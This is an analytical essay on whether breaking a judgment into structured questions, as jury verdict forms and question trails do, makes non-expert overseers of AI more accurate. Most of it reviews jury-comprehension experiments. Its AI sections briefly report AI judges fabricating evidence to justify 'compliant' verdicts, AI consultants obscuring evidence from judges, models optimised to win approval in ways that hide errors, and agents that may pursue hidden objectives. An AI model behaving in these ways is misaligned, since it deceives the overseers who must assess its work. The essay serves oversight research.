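# Does breaking a judgment into structured questions make non-expert overseers more accurate?

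## General verdicts, special verdicts and structured oversight of AI

Human oversight of artificial intelligence depends on people judging whether an AI system's answer is right, its plan is safe, or its research report supports its conclusions. Many of these people are non-expert overseers, meaning that they could not reliably have produced the work themselves. A weaker AI model that grades a stronger one is in the same position. One proposal for helping them is decomposition, which splits the judgment into sub-questions, has the overseer answer each one, and combines the answers. The alternative is a holistic verdict, a single overall judgment with no recorded answers to sub-questions. Courts have faced this choice for centuries, because jurors apply law they never studied, and researchers have tested how the form of the questions affects what jurors understand and decide.

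*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for long AI-written reports, gives a short example about solar energy. It begins with a cited claim that certain solar cells have passed 45% efficiency in the laboratory, attributes the gain to layers of different semiconductor materials, and ends by asserting, without a source, that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane. A lay reader who gives one overall verdict may well accept the hurricane claim because the first claim has a citation, but would probably catch it if asked whether each claim has a source. A list of questions alone, however, would not equip that reader to judge whether the layers really explain the efficiency.

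The problem grows as AI outputs get longer and more complex. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual answers, agents' plans and possible deception. Without AI help, and with three raters voting on each item, people were right 62.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure doesn't estimate how accurate overseers are in general, but it leaves plenty of room for a better procedure to improve accuracy on such tasks.

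### The verdict forms

A general verdict states only the jury's conclusion, such as liable or not liable, guilty or not guilty. Gusdorff (2021), in *An appellate perspective on verdict forms*, cites California's civil statute, under which the jury "pronounces generally upon all or any of the issues" for one side or the other. In a special verdict, the jury gives only a written finding on each disputed fact, and the judge applies the law to those findings to decide the outcome. *Rule 49* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court use a special verdict or a general verdict with written questions, in which the jury answers factual questions and also gives the overall verdict. Those answers can contradict the verdict, and the rule sets out what the court may do when they do.

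*Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) illustrates the special verdict with an English case of 1884, Regina v. Dudley and Stephens, in which shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a member of their crew. The jury stated the facts and asked the court to decide what followed from them. The judge had ordered this form of verdict because officials wanted a conviction and feared that jurors would acquit men whom the public admired.

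An American judge cannot do the same in a criminal trial today, because the jury itself must decide guilt. Any written questions have to accompany an overall verdict. Sood calls this hybrid a "special verdict" and reserves "true special verdict" for the older form, so research on special verdicts in criminal cases often concerns general verdicts with written questions. Criminal courts mostly avoid both forms. At the fraud trial of the entrepreneur Elizabeth Holmes, jurors sat for eighteen weeks and received nearly forty pages of legal instructions, along with a general verdict form that gave no guidance on how to proceed. One juror drew up a worksheet listing the criteria for conviction on each count, and the jury asked a court official for photocopies.

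Judges in several other countries write such a worksheet for the jury. It is called a question trail, a decision tree or, in England, a route to verdict, and it lists factual questions in an order that leads jurors to a verdict. *Tempest in a Teapot* (Comiskey, 2016) describes a tree for first-degree murder from a leading Canadian manual of jury instructions. Jurors first decide whether the defendant caused the victim's death. If not, the verdict is not guilty and the inquiry ends. If so, they decide whether the defendant caused the death unlawfully, since Canadian law requires an unlawful act, such as an assault, before the conduct is criminal. If they answer yes, the next question is "Did the defendant have the state of mind required for murder?" If the answer is no, the verdict is manslaughter. If it is yes, jurors decide whether the murder was both planned and deliberate. If it was, the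 verdict is first-degree murder; if not, it is second-degree murder. A question about a defence goes where the defence would affect the outcome, so one about provocation would come after state of mind and before planning.

The tree reminds jurors to consider the required state of mind but doesn't define it, so they have to get the definition from the judge's directions. A judge can also write the definition into the question. *The Crown Court Compendium Part I* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the guidance for Crown Court judges in England and Wales, gives an example for a wounding charge where the defendant admits the stabbing: "When D stabbed W, did D intend to cause W really serious injury?" A juror can answer that without remembering how the law defines the offence.

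### Rubrics, checklists and divided tasks

In AI oversight the nearest counterpart is the rubric, a written list of criteria for scoring a piece of work. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and argue that a rubric's criteria should be explicit, organised, divisible into mutually independent units, and open to checks that another evaluator could reproduce. An analytic rubric has separate scores for dimensions such as clarity and completeness. An atomic rubric is a checklist of propositions that the evaluator marks true or false.

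The rubric in *DEER* shows how much work can go into writing one. A panel of experts started from 80 existing standards for writing and evaluating reports, across 20 fields. They condensed these into seven dimensions and 25 subdimensions, then turned the subdimensions into 46 criteria and finally 101 items. Some items concern coverage (whether the report contains a required component wherever it should) and others quality (how well the report executes it). The list has no branches, and a failed item only counts towards a score, unlike in the murder tree, where a "no" on causation settles the charge at once.

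Decomposition can also mean dividing the task itself. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes splitting a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until a human could reliably oversee each one. Its example is a 2021 attempt to summarise whole books with a version of GPT-3 that could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. The subtasks can also go to different people. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks beyond any single expert and relies heavily on complementary labels, which mark an answer as wrong without identifying the right one. Enough of these weak judgments yield an estimate of how often an AI system is correct, even though nobody involved could have marked the whole test.

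### Who writes, who answers, who combines

Each of these arrangements involves dividing a judgment into questions, answering them, and combining the answers, and different people or machines can do each job. Shi and colleagues, for instance, tested a procedure in which a model splits an item into subtasks, answers those it is confident about, and leaves the rest to a human rater. The model then assembles a final response for the rater to review.

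| Arrangement | Writes the questions | Answers them | Combines the answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special verdict | Judge | Jury | Judge |
| General verdict with written questions | Judge | Jury | Jury, with a check by the judge |
| English route to verdict | Judge, after discussion with the advocates | Jury | Jury |
| Holmes worksheet | A juror | Jury | Jury |
| Rubric in *DEER* | Panel of experts | AI judge | Formula |
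| Subtasks in Shi and colleagues | AI model | AI model and human rater | AI model, with review by the rater |

An experiment that compares a general verdict with a special verdict changes two of these jobs at once, because jurors receive questions and the judge draws the conclusion in their place. If the outcomes differ, either change could be responsible. Who wrote the questions also matters a great deal, because non-experts who answer an expert's questions rely on some of the expert's knowledge. Their success would be weak evidence of how well they would do with questions that they, or the model under review, had written.

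Courts also have a safeguard at the drafting stage. English judges must discuss written directions with the advocates before the jury sees them. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that fails to demand a missing question loses the right to have the jury decide that issue, so each side has a reason to read the list closely. Experts wrote the criteria in *DEER* and had colleagues review them, but none of them had a client who could lose because of an omission.

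### What "accurate" can mean

The best way to test a verdict is to compare it with a known correct answer. *Writeup*, a progress report on experiments with debate as an oversight method, describes two expert debaters arguing over short, tricky physics problems before a judge. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, within ten minutes. But answer keys also contain errors. Shi and colleagues required at least 90% of a dataset's reference answers to be right, a sensible threshold that still allows up to one in ten to be wrong.

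Most work that needs oversight has no known correct answer, so researchers build cases that do. They can script a trial so that the law permits only one verdict, or plant errors in a document and count how many a reader finds. They can also create the gap in expertise artificially. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker language models in place of human judges of stronger ones. Constructed cases are less realistic, however, and those that can be built with a clear answer may suit sub-questions unusually well.

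Failing that, studies measure agreement with an expert, or in jury research with the trial judge. Experts are an imperfect standard. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI research reports, three experts to a pair. Two experts preferred the same report 71.4% of the time. Since two people choosing at random between two reports would agree about half the time, researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

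κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Corrected for chance, agreement was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.428, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement was higher on law and regulation (0.503) than on the arts (0.348). A procedure that matched one expert's choices 71% of the time would therefore do about as well as another expert, and it might be copying the first expert's mistakes.

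Agreement among raters is even weaker evidence of accuracy. *The Stability Trap* (2026) examined AI judges that check whether an output followed its instructions. Their verdicts were highly consistent, but their reasoning was not, and they often made up evidence to support a verdict of "compliant". The study did not compare the verdicts with correct ones. A change in verdicts is equally hard to interpret. *Diverging Decisions?*, a comparison of jury verdict procedures, found that special verdicts made mock jurors less likely to find for the plaintiff, which could have made their verdicts more accurate or less.

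Comprehension and confidence are easier to measure than accuracy and are often measured instead. In a study of 797 jurors who watched the same simulated trial, summarised by Maddison and colleagues, most felt that the judge's directions were easy to understand, but fewer than a third fully understood them in the legal terms the judge had used. So confidence is a poor guide even to comprehension. Comprehension doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a juror may restate a rule perfectly and misapply it, or apply it properly to facts that the juror has got wrong. An overseer needs applied comprehension, which is the ability to apply a rule correctly to facts, and a sound view of the facts themselves. Shi and colleagues record each rater's confidence on a five-point scale and score the answer separately.

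### Five premises

Five premises underlie the claim that non-expert overseers are more accurate when a judgment is broken into structured questions than when they give a holistic verdict.

1. The questions convey the standard. A juror who reaches "the state of mind required for murder" with a mistaken idea of that state of mind will give a confident and wrong answer. An overseer who has to say whether a report is "rigorous" is no better off.

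2. Each sub-question is easier to answer correctly than the whole. This is plausible for missing citations and much less so for subtle errors in a specialised field. Han and colleagues warn that non-expert evaluators can miss such errors even with a detailed rubric, and they supply notes from specialists for that reason. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If a subtask is itself of this kind, splitting the work has only moved the difficulty.

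3. The answers do not merely repeat an overall impression. Chen and colleagues ask for mutually independent criteria, but independent wording does not guarantee independent answers. A reader who has decided that a report is good may tick all 101 items on the strength of that one decision. Deference could produce the same pattern: *Confirmation bias* (2025) argues that evaluators who believe an AI system knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not.

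4. The answers combine into the right verdict. Bowkis and colleagues consider safety assessments that draw on many research results, each of them correct within its stated uncertainty. If the results share assumptions or methods, their uncertainties rise and fall together, and anyone who combines them as if they were independent will be far too confident.

5. The list covers what matters, even when someone has shaped the work to satisfy it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, found that its rubrics covered about 97% of the major weaknesses that expert reviewers raised. That is impressive coverage, but the gaps fell mainly in papers about which the experts had most to say. Optimisation makes this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train a model to win human approval, the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers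 are least likely to catch.

Some of the premises are more doubtful than others, and a procedure can work despite some weakness in each, as long as it makes fewer errors than a holistic verdict. We can learn least from juries about the fifth premise. English advocates see the route to verdict before their closing speeches and can address its questions, but by then the evidence is complete, whereas a developer can repeatedly train a model on rubric scores before anyone relies on its work.

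### Where the jury analogy runs out

Jurors deliberate, and in *Diverging Decisions?* a significant number of those who favoured the plaintiff beforehand found the defendant not liable after discussion. A question trail may help a jury partly by giving all twelve people the same point to argue about at the same time. Human raters of AI outputs often work alone, and Shi and colleagues took the most common of three separate answers. A checklist would not give a rater working alone the benefit of a more focused discussion.

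Jurors also hear two sides, and each side has reason to bring out evidence that the other obscures. An overseer with an AI-written report has only the AI's account. This resembles what oversight researchers call consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer and a weaker judge questions it. In debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments, both human and AI judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. A sub-question cannot help much if the overseer never sees the evidence needed to answer it.

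Jurors also decide what has already happened, such as whether a defendant intended to cause serious injury in a stabbing, and they can draw on witnesses, records and objects. Some of the most important judgments in AI oversight are forecasts. The safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues discuss estimate the probability that the next generation of AI agents is not pursuing a hidden objective. Developers cannot test that directly by putting a model where it could do serious harm and watching, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. The overseer must then judge how far good behaviour in each test predicts good behaviour after release, a question that has no equivalent on a murder jury's tree.

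## Do written questions help lay jurors understand and apply the law?

The first of the five premises is that the questions convey the standard to someone who has never studied it. Jury researchers have worked on this for decades because jurors often don't understand the law when a judge explains it. In most American jurisdictions, judges use pattern instructions, which are standard passages written by committees of judges and lawyers for use in many trials. The committees have tended to put legal accuracy ahead of clarity, and judges are reluctant to change approved wording because a small error can lead an appeals court to overturn the verdict.

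### What jurors take from ordinary instructions

In *Jury Instructions*, Steele and Thornburg (1988) played recordings of five pattern instructions to 60 people who had come for jury service in Dallas. Each person heard an instruction once and then explained it in their own words. The researchers checked these explanations against a list of the legally important points. People explained 12.85% of the points correctly, got 1.5% wrong and left out the other 86%. For an instruction about later events that interrupt a chain of causation, they explained 5.83% correctly.

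Steele and Thornburg count an omission as a failure to understand, which is probably too harsh. Someone who hears a long instruction once, knowing nothing about the case, may understand a point but forget it a minute later, or may leave it out because it seems obvious. The test therefore measures memory as well as comprehension, and problems with each need different remedies.

In *Toward Criminal Jury Instructions that Jurors Can Understand*, Severance, Greene and Loftus (1984) tested college students who had watched an hour-long film of a burglary trial. They used multiple-choice questions, which depend less on memory. Students who heard no instructions got 35.6% of the questions about the law wrong. Hearing the full set of Washington State pattern instructions reduced errors by only about a sixth, to 29.6%.

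To test whether they could apply the law, the students also read short accounts of new situations and rated how far they agreed with a proposed legal conclusion. Students who heard the pattern instruction on intent agreed less with the correct conclusions than students who heard no instructions. Some 29% doubted that anyone could ever prove a mental state such as intent beyond a reasonable doubt, although the law requires that proof for a conviction. A juror with that belief could never answer yes to the Canadian murder tree's question about "the state of mind required for murder", however strong the evidence.

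### Plainer wording

Rewriting the instructions helps, sometimes a great deal. Steele and Thornburg, two lawyers with no advanced training in composition, rewrote their five instructions with shorter sentences and more common words. For example, they replaced "Mere presence alone, however, will not constitute one a party to the offense" with a plain statement that being at the scene of a crime does not make a person an accomplice. The share of points explained correctly rose from 12.85% to 23.59%. (The article's text gives 24.59%, but the percentages in its table add up to 100 only with the lower figure.) The causation instruction improved most, from 5.83% to 29.67%, so better wording can help with difficult ideas too.

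Elwork, Alfini and Sales got larger gains by rewriting the instructions twice, according to Steele and Thornburg's summary of their work. Volunteers from the voter rolls of Lincoln, Nebraska, watched a film of a judge reading instructions for an attempted-murder case, then answered 89 short-answer questions each. The average volunteer answered 51% correctly with the pattern wording, 66% with the first rewrite and 80% with the second.

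Severance and colleagues found much less when they tested rewritten instructions on 306 current and former jurors. Errors on the multiple-choice questions fell only from 24.3% to 22.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The only clear improvement was on how jurors may use a defendant's previous convictions, where errors fell from 44.5% to 36.3%. The published test statistics imply a conventionally small effect, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the gain in applying that instruction to new situations was about the same size. The researchers also added a sentence to the instruction on intent, explaining that intent can be proved beyond a reasonable doubt, but jurors applied the new version no better than the old one.

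These results may differ because some teams rewrote the legal instructions more thoroughly than others. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors*, a review of the international evidence, suggests that some of the instructions in the Severance experiments were still fairly complex after revision. The review finds that plain wording improved comprehension in nearly every experiment that tested it. The exceptions are two linked experiments by Wiener and colleagues on death-penalty instructions, in which the version meant to be simpler was a single 52-word sentence.

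Jurors can still misunderstand the law when it is put to them as a badly worded question. Steele and Thornburg describe a 1956 Texas case, Whited v. Powell, in which the court asked the jury whether a driver had noticed the plaintiffs' danger in time to avoid a collision. The question was a single long sentence that also covered ordinary care, the means available to the driver, and the safety of himself, his passenger and his car. One juror told the others that answering yes would make the driver "the same as a murderer", and another juror changed his vote as a result. The Texas Supreme Court accepted that the jury had misread the question but refused a new trial.

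Simplifying instructions can also do harm if it removes information. Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions* summarises an analysis of published experiments, which found that mock jurors gave more punitive verdicts when they received less information, whatever the instructions were about.

### A written copy

Thomas tested the effect of giving jurors a written copy of the judge's legal direction on 243 people who had come for jury service in Winchester, England. They watched an hour-long filmed trial and deliberated in groups of nine to twelve. The Scottish Government review reports that 31% of those who only heard the direction correctly answered both questions about self-defence, compared with 48% of those who also had it in writing. On a jury of twelve, about two more people would understand the rule, but about six still would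 not.

Other results are less consistent. Kramer and Koenig questioned 600 Michigan jurors immediately after criminal trials and found that written instructions significantly improved comprehension. In Wisconsin, Heuer and Penrod persuaded 29 judges to choose at random which of 67 juries would receive written instructions, and found no improvement. But the Wisconsin jurors could take the questionnaire home, and they completed it about two days after the trial on average, without the instructions. The Scottish review attributes the null result to this delay. However, the analysis that Palo Alto University summarises found that a written format did not help across published experiments.

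A written copy of the judge's directions may help jurors more during deliberation than in a later test. Diamond and colleagues recorded 50 civil juries in Arizona, all of which had a written copy. Of the jurors' references to the law, 79% were accurate, and other jurors corrected about half of the mistakes. In Ellsworth's recorded mock juries, which had no written copy, about half of the statements about the law were wrong, and other jurors corrected only 12% of the errors. The Scottish review warns that the cases and methods differed, so the written directions may explain only part of the gap. Still, jurors with a copy can use it to settle disagreements in which they might otherwise defer to the most confident speaker.

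### Experiments on question trails

Ede and Goodman-Delahunty compared a written summary of legal directions with a question trail. They showed 183 adults in Australia an hour-long filmed trial with the same spoken directions. Some participants then received the summary, some received the trail, and the rest received neither. According to the Scottish Government review, the summary improved scores on simple questions, which people could answer by recognising a correct statement of the law, while the trail made little difference. On complex questions, which required a deeper grasp of how the law applies, the trail significantly improved scores, while the summary made no significant difference.

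This is the best evidence among the smaller experiments that a trail has a benefit that a written copy does not. However, participants did not deliberate, and each question had only two possible answers, so anyone guessing would get about half of them right. The review reports that the result was significant but does not give its size. With three equal groups in a sample of this size, a gap between two of them had to reach about 0.36 standard deviations to be significant. The measured benefit was therefore probably not trivial, although small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect.

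Semmler and Brewer found a weaker result among 234 adults, who heard a 700-word summary of a self-defence case. Participants applied the law to that case, in which the self-defence claim should have failed, and to new situations. They scored higher on both tasks with a flowchart, but neither gain was statistically significant. On the new situations, the flowchart helped only people who had also heard a recording of a judge explaining the law.

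In a more realistic setting, Wiener and colleagues had 665 participants watch two and a half hours of a capital murder trial and its sentencing hearing, then deliberate for up to 20 minutes. A question trail significantly improved scores on a comprehension test that included applying the law to facts. Plain-language directions improved scores more. These directions explained what a mitigating factor was, but the trail did not, so jurors with the trail had to answer questions containing a term they might not have understood.

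McKay, Nolan and Smithson found only limited support for question trails. They gave 92 people written summaries of three cases, along with recorded directions, then asked them to justify their verdicts in writing and scored the justifications for quality. The trail significantly improved performance in the aggravated robbery case but not in the kidnapping or indecent assault cases. Kelly ran four experiments in Tasmania and found clear gains on both abstract and applied questions. But participants received the trail along with a transcript, written directions and a chronology, any of which could have contributed to the gains.

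Three experiments found no significant benefit from written questions. Essex and Goodman-Delahunty showed a 45-minute film of a sexual assault trial to 236 people who had come for jury service in Sydney. The law in the case was fairly easy, and scores were high with or without the questions, which left little room for improvement. Ogloff showed 545 people a two-and-a-half-hour film and let them deliberate for up to two hours. The researchers watched recordings of the deliberations and found that few juries used the questions at all.

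Dann and colleagues tested whether a decision tree helped jurors use DNA evidence to judge how likely it was that hairs on a discarded sweatshirt came from the accused. The tree had no significant effect on their comprehension. Only seven of the 20 juries that received it used it at all, and just two tried to work through the questions. Both gave up about halfway, when the discussion moved on to related evidence. The null result is discouraging because this task is closer to AI oversight than most of the others. The jurors were assessing technical evidence instead of applying a legal rule.

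The Scottish review gives little weight to these null results because the experiments were flawed. That is fair to the Sydney study, but the review is somewhat lenient towards the trail overall. Ogloff's experiment was more realistic than Ede and Goodman-Delahunty's, and jurors ignoring an aid is a failure that would also matter in court. The judge's spoken directions did not tell jurors how to use the aid in any of the three experiments, but courts could easily add that instruction. AI oversight can prevent overseers from skipping the sub-questions by requiring an answer to each one before they can submit a verdict. The experiments with Ogloff's and Dann's juries therefore provide little evidence about questions that people actually answer.

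### Four kinds of instruction compared

*Asking the Right Questions* (Spivak, Ogloff and Clough, 2019) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,007 adults called for jury service in the Australian state of Victoria. The researchers compared standard instructions, plain-language instructions, a checklist, and fact-based instructions. Fact-based instructions are a question trail with the legal concepts written into the questions, as in the English wounding example. According to Spivak's doctoral thesis on the same research, *Asking the right questions* (2017), groups of 10 to 12 took part in a day-long simulated trial that included deliberation. The researchers tested participants before the trial, again before deliberation and, where time allowed, after deliberation.

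Before deliberation, people who had heard the standard instructions were significantly worse at putting the law into their own words than people in each of the other groups. Any of the three alternatives therefore helped people explain the law. Results for applying it were mixed:

| Test of applied comprehension | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True/false questions | Fact-based group significantly higher than all others | No result reported |
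| Multiple-choice questions | No significant differences | Fact-based group significantly higher |

If fact-based questions simply made people better at applying the law, scores on both kinds of test should have been higher before deliberation. The true/false items may have been easier, so that a partial understanding was enough for them but not for the multiple-choice items. Discussion might then have completed that understanding, with the written questions keeping each group on the relevant points. Consistent with this, Spivak reports that the effect of instruction type depended on deliberation, and describes the fact-based group's scores afterwards as far higher than everyone else's.

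The result after deliberation is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers tested only some of the groups at that stage, and groups with time to spare may have differed from groups that ran late. Group members also influence one another, since one well-informed juror can raise everyone's score. The 1,007 participants formed roughly 84 to 101 groups in total, or 21 to 25 for each kind of instruction if the researchers divided them evenly.

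In an experiment this large, with about 250 people per condition, a difference between two groups can also be statistically significant even if it is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. The true/false advantage could be much larger than that, but a court, or anyone designing a form for overseers, cannot work out from "significantly higher" alone how many errors the questions would prevent. Thomas's 17-point gain from a written copy is easier to interpret, even though her experiment was smaller.

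Baguley, Masser and McKimmie (2020), in *Re-evaluating how to measure jurors’ comprehension and application of jury instructions*, argue that existing tests make it hard to know how well jurors understand what they hear. Grixoni (2025), comparing ways of presenting instructions, found that people sometimes chose a correct answer despite misinterpreting the law, and that they struggled to apply instructions in less straightforward situations. So when two test formats give different results, as in the Victorian experiment, the difference may partly reflect how often people can answer each one correctly without understanding the law.

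### Jurors in real trials

For a long time, most of the evidence on question trails from real courts was jurors' opinions. In New Zealand, Young and colleagues found that all the jurors who had received a trail found it useful. Heuer and Penrod found that jurors who had a trail felt better informed and more confident in their verdicts, especially after long and complex trials. But the English research on directions showed that jurors can feel they understand the law when they don't.

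Spivak, Ogloff and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Fact‐Based Instructions on Juror Application of the Law*, tested how well jurors understood and applied the law. They compared 287 jurors from 45 trials in New Zealand, where judges gave fact-based instructions, with 176 jurors from 41 trials in Australia, where judges gave standard ones. Jurors had to recognise legal concepts, explain them from memory, and apply them to short scenarios in which the law gave a clear answer. The New Zealand jurors were significantly better at applying the law, but the two groups did not differ significantly in recognising or recalling legal concepts.

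Ede and Goodman-Delahunty found a similar pattern, in which the trail helped with complex questions and did little for simple ones. The agreement is reassuring because the studies have different weaknesses. The Australian experiment was artificial, but the researchers controlled what each participant received. The field study involved real jurors who had just decided real cases, but nobody assigned the instructions at random, and the jurors' countries, judges and trials differed.

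Spivak and colleagues adjusted for trial length, jurors' education, and the word count and readability of the instructions. This accounts for some alternative explanations, such as New Zealand jurors hearing shorter or clearer directions. It cannot account for every other difference between the two court systems, such as how judges talk to juries or which jurors agree to take part. The researchers heard from an average of about six jurors per trial in New Zealand and four in Australia, so many jurors' results are missing. Better application of the law in a test also may not be reflected in verdicts. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that fact-based instructions did not improve agreement between judges and juries.

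### Which part of a question trail does the work

A question trail changes several things at once. It puts the law on paper, usually in plainer words, divides it into ordered questions, and often names the facts of the case. Clough, Spivak and colleagues (2018), in *The Judge as Cartographer and Guide*, point to this combination as an advantage, since earlier reforms brought only modest improvements and the fact-based approach brings together many features that research supports. But it makes it hard to tell which features an AI developer should copy. The comparisons so far vary in how well they separate them:

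| Comparison | What the groups shared | What differed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elwork and colleagues: pattern or rewritten instructions | The case and spoken delivery | Wording and organisation |
| Thomas: spoken directions, with or without a written copy | The trial and the legal rule | The written page |
| Ede and Goodman-Delahunty: written summary or trail | The trial, spoken directions and having something on paper | Question form, with any changes in wording or factual detail |
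| Spivak and colleagues, Victoria: plain-language or fact-based instructions | The simulated trial | Question form, order and case facts |
| Spivak and colleagues, field study: New Zealand or Australia | The comprehension tasks | Court system, cases and instructions |

Having the law in writing cannot fully explain the benefit of written questions. In the experiment by Ede and Goodman-Delahunty, both the summary and the question trail gave people the law in writing, but only the trail improved scores on complex questions. Plainer wording is unlikely to fully explain the benefit either, because the fact-based group in Victoria scored higher than the plain-language group on true/false questions about applying the law, and the New Zealand advantage remained after adjustment for readability.

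In Wiener and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, plain directions worked better than the question trail. The results are compatible if questions help people apply a standard only once they understand the words in it. A trail that asks about mitigating factors without explaining them does not resolve the main difficulty. This is probably the best reading of the evidence, though none of the comparisons changed only the question form.

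It would not be hard to design an experiment that separates the effect of asking questions from the effect of naming the facts of the case. Researchers could give all participants the same law on paper, in the same plain words. One group would read it as statements, another as general questions, and a third as questions that name the facts of the case. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the question form, and comparing the last two would show the effect of including the case facts.

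How researchers test jurors matters as much as which groups they compare. In the English question about the stabbing, the judge has already matched the legal rule to the relevant event, so the juror still has to decide what the defendant intended but not which act the rule concerns. Jurors lose that help when researchers test them on new scenarios, as in the New Zealand and Australian field study. Any gain on such a test must come from something jurors can apply to another case, so the test may well understate how much the questions helped in the original trial.

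For AI oversight, a general rubric is therefore a different aid from a set of questions about one particular output. A fact-based question about the solar energy report would be "Does the report give a source for the claim that the panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane?" A general item would be "Does every claim have a source?", which leaves the reader to find the claims. General items take much less work because developers can reuse them for thousands of reports, but they are closer to a checklist, and in Victoria the checklist group did worse than the fact-based group on true/false application.

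## Do special verdicts make outcomes more accurate or only different?

Better comprehension matters to a court only if it leads to better verdicts. Most experiments on verdict forms measure whether the form changes the outcome, and only a comparison of real juries with their trial judges comes close to measuring accuracy.

### An early experiment with similar verdicts

In 1990, Wiggins and Breckler published an experiment in which people watched a video of a civil trial for defamation, a false statement that harms someone's reputation. Some participants gave a general verdict, while others answered a set of factual questions on a special verdict form. According to *Diverging Decisions?*, the two groups made similar decisions about liability. The special-verdict group awarded higher compensatory damages, money meant to cover a plaintiff's losses, but the experiment had no correct sum to compare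 the awards with.

People who used the special form also understood the burden of proof (the rule about which side has to prove a point) better than the other group, but they were no better at applying it to new situations (Nepveu, 2003, *Beyond "Guilty" or "Not Guilty"*). By contrast, New Zealand jurors with question trails applied the law better but did not recognise or recall it better. Jurors who are repeatedly asked whether the plaintiff has proved something may learn which side has to prove it without learning how much evidence is enough.

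Wiggins and Breckler offered two explanations for the similar verdicts. One was that jurors could easily see what each answer would lead to, so they answered in line with their overall impressions of the parties. The other was that two biases cancelled out. The number of questions may have hurt the plaintiff, who could lose on any of them, while the emphasis on two claims of defamation may have hurt the defendant. If the second explanation is right, a case with only one claim could produce quite different verdicts under the two forms.

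### Four verdict procedures in one case

*Diverging Decisions?*, published in December 2025, used a single-claim version of the same case. In the first experiment, 267 people read about a maid whose employer implied that she had stolen an expensive piece of jewellery, which later turned up in his home. She said he then repeated the allegation to a country club where she hoped to work, and that nobody would hire her.

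The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four procedures. One group gave a general verdict, and another gave a special verdict. The other two gave a general verdict and also wrote down the legal and factual support for each side, either before or after deciding. The special verdict form had four yes-or-no questions:

| Question, in short | Answer that favoured the plaintiff | Share who gave it |
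| --- | --- | --- |
| Did the plaintiff prove that the defendant made a defamatory statement against her? | Yes | 67.6% |
| Did she prove that the statement injured her? | Yes | 67.6% |
| Did she prove malice or reckless disregard for her interests? | Yes | 49.3% |
| Did the defendant prove that the statement was true? | No | 83.1% |

The plaintiff needed all four answers in her favor to win, so at most 35 of the 71 people with this form (49%) could have found for her. Across all four groups, 176 people found for her, so at least 141 of the other 196 participants (about 72%) must have done so.

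The researchers also estimated the difference as odds ratios, after adjusting for participants' emotions and their impressions of the parties and their cases. The odds of a finding for the plaintiff were 12.94 times as high with a plain general verdict as with the special verdict. They were 11.94 times as high when people wrote reasons after a general verdict, and 4.78 times as high when they wrote reasons first. An odds ratio of 12.94 would raise a probability of 50% to 93%, which is less than double. The estimates are also imprecise. Based on its standard error, the plausible range for the plain general verdict's ratio is roughly 4 to 40.

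Writing reasons made no clear difference by itself. Liu had earlier found that judges in China were less influenced by emotion when they wrote their reasons before deciding, but the defamation case aroused little emotion. The experiment also could not show whether any of the procedures reduced racial bias. The researchers varied the plaintiff's race only through her name, 44% of participants failed a question about her race, and race had no detectable effect on verdicts.

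The four groups did not differ significantly in how strong they thought each side's case was, or in how confident they were. So the special form seems to have changed the outcome without changing what people thought of the evidence. Whether this made verdicts more accurate depends on which verdict was correct. If the defendant should have been found liable, the special form cut the share of correct verdicts from at least 72% to at most 49%, and if not, it raised the share from at most 28% to at least 51%.

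The general verdicts may have been too generous to the plaintiff. Because the researchers assigned people at random, about half of those who gave general verdicts would presumably also have doubted that the defendant acted with malice or reckless disregard. Yet at least 72% found for the plaintiff. Either more than a fifth of the general-verdict group did so without being convinced on that point, or being asked the question made people harder to convince. If the first explanation is right, the special form corrected a failure to apply the law, but if the second is right, it may have made the plaintiff's task harder than the law requires.

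The researchers lean towards thinking that special verdicts are unfair to plaintiffs. They argue that a fairly ambiguous case should produce about as many verdicts for one side as for the other. But the plaintiff had to prove her case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it was more likely than not to be true. She should therefore lose if the evidence is evenly balanced, so an even split of verdicts is a poor standard of fairness.

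The researchers also suggest that participants probably didn't realise what their answers would lead to, and so could not match the outcome to their overall view of the case. That is plausible, but the instructions on the form were to award damages after answering yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth. Participants who read this before answering could have worked out how to make the plaintiff win. The researchers propose that future studies ask people which verdict they think they have given, which would be a simple way to find out.

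### The same case before deliberating juries

In the second experiment, 220 people listened to a 75-minute recording of the trial, then deliberated over Zoom in 49 small juries. Some juries gave a general verdict. The others answered the same four questions and, for each, recorded how many members agreed, which evidence they relied on and why they reached that answer. Of the juries that answered the questions, 92.6% found the defendant not liable, compared with 40.9% of those that gave a general verdict.

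This looks like an enormous effect, but the two groups also had different voting rules. A jury giving a general verdict had to be unanimous within 30 minutes, or the researchers counted it as hung. Juries with the special form could decide each question by majority and could not hang. The published counts imply these results:

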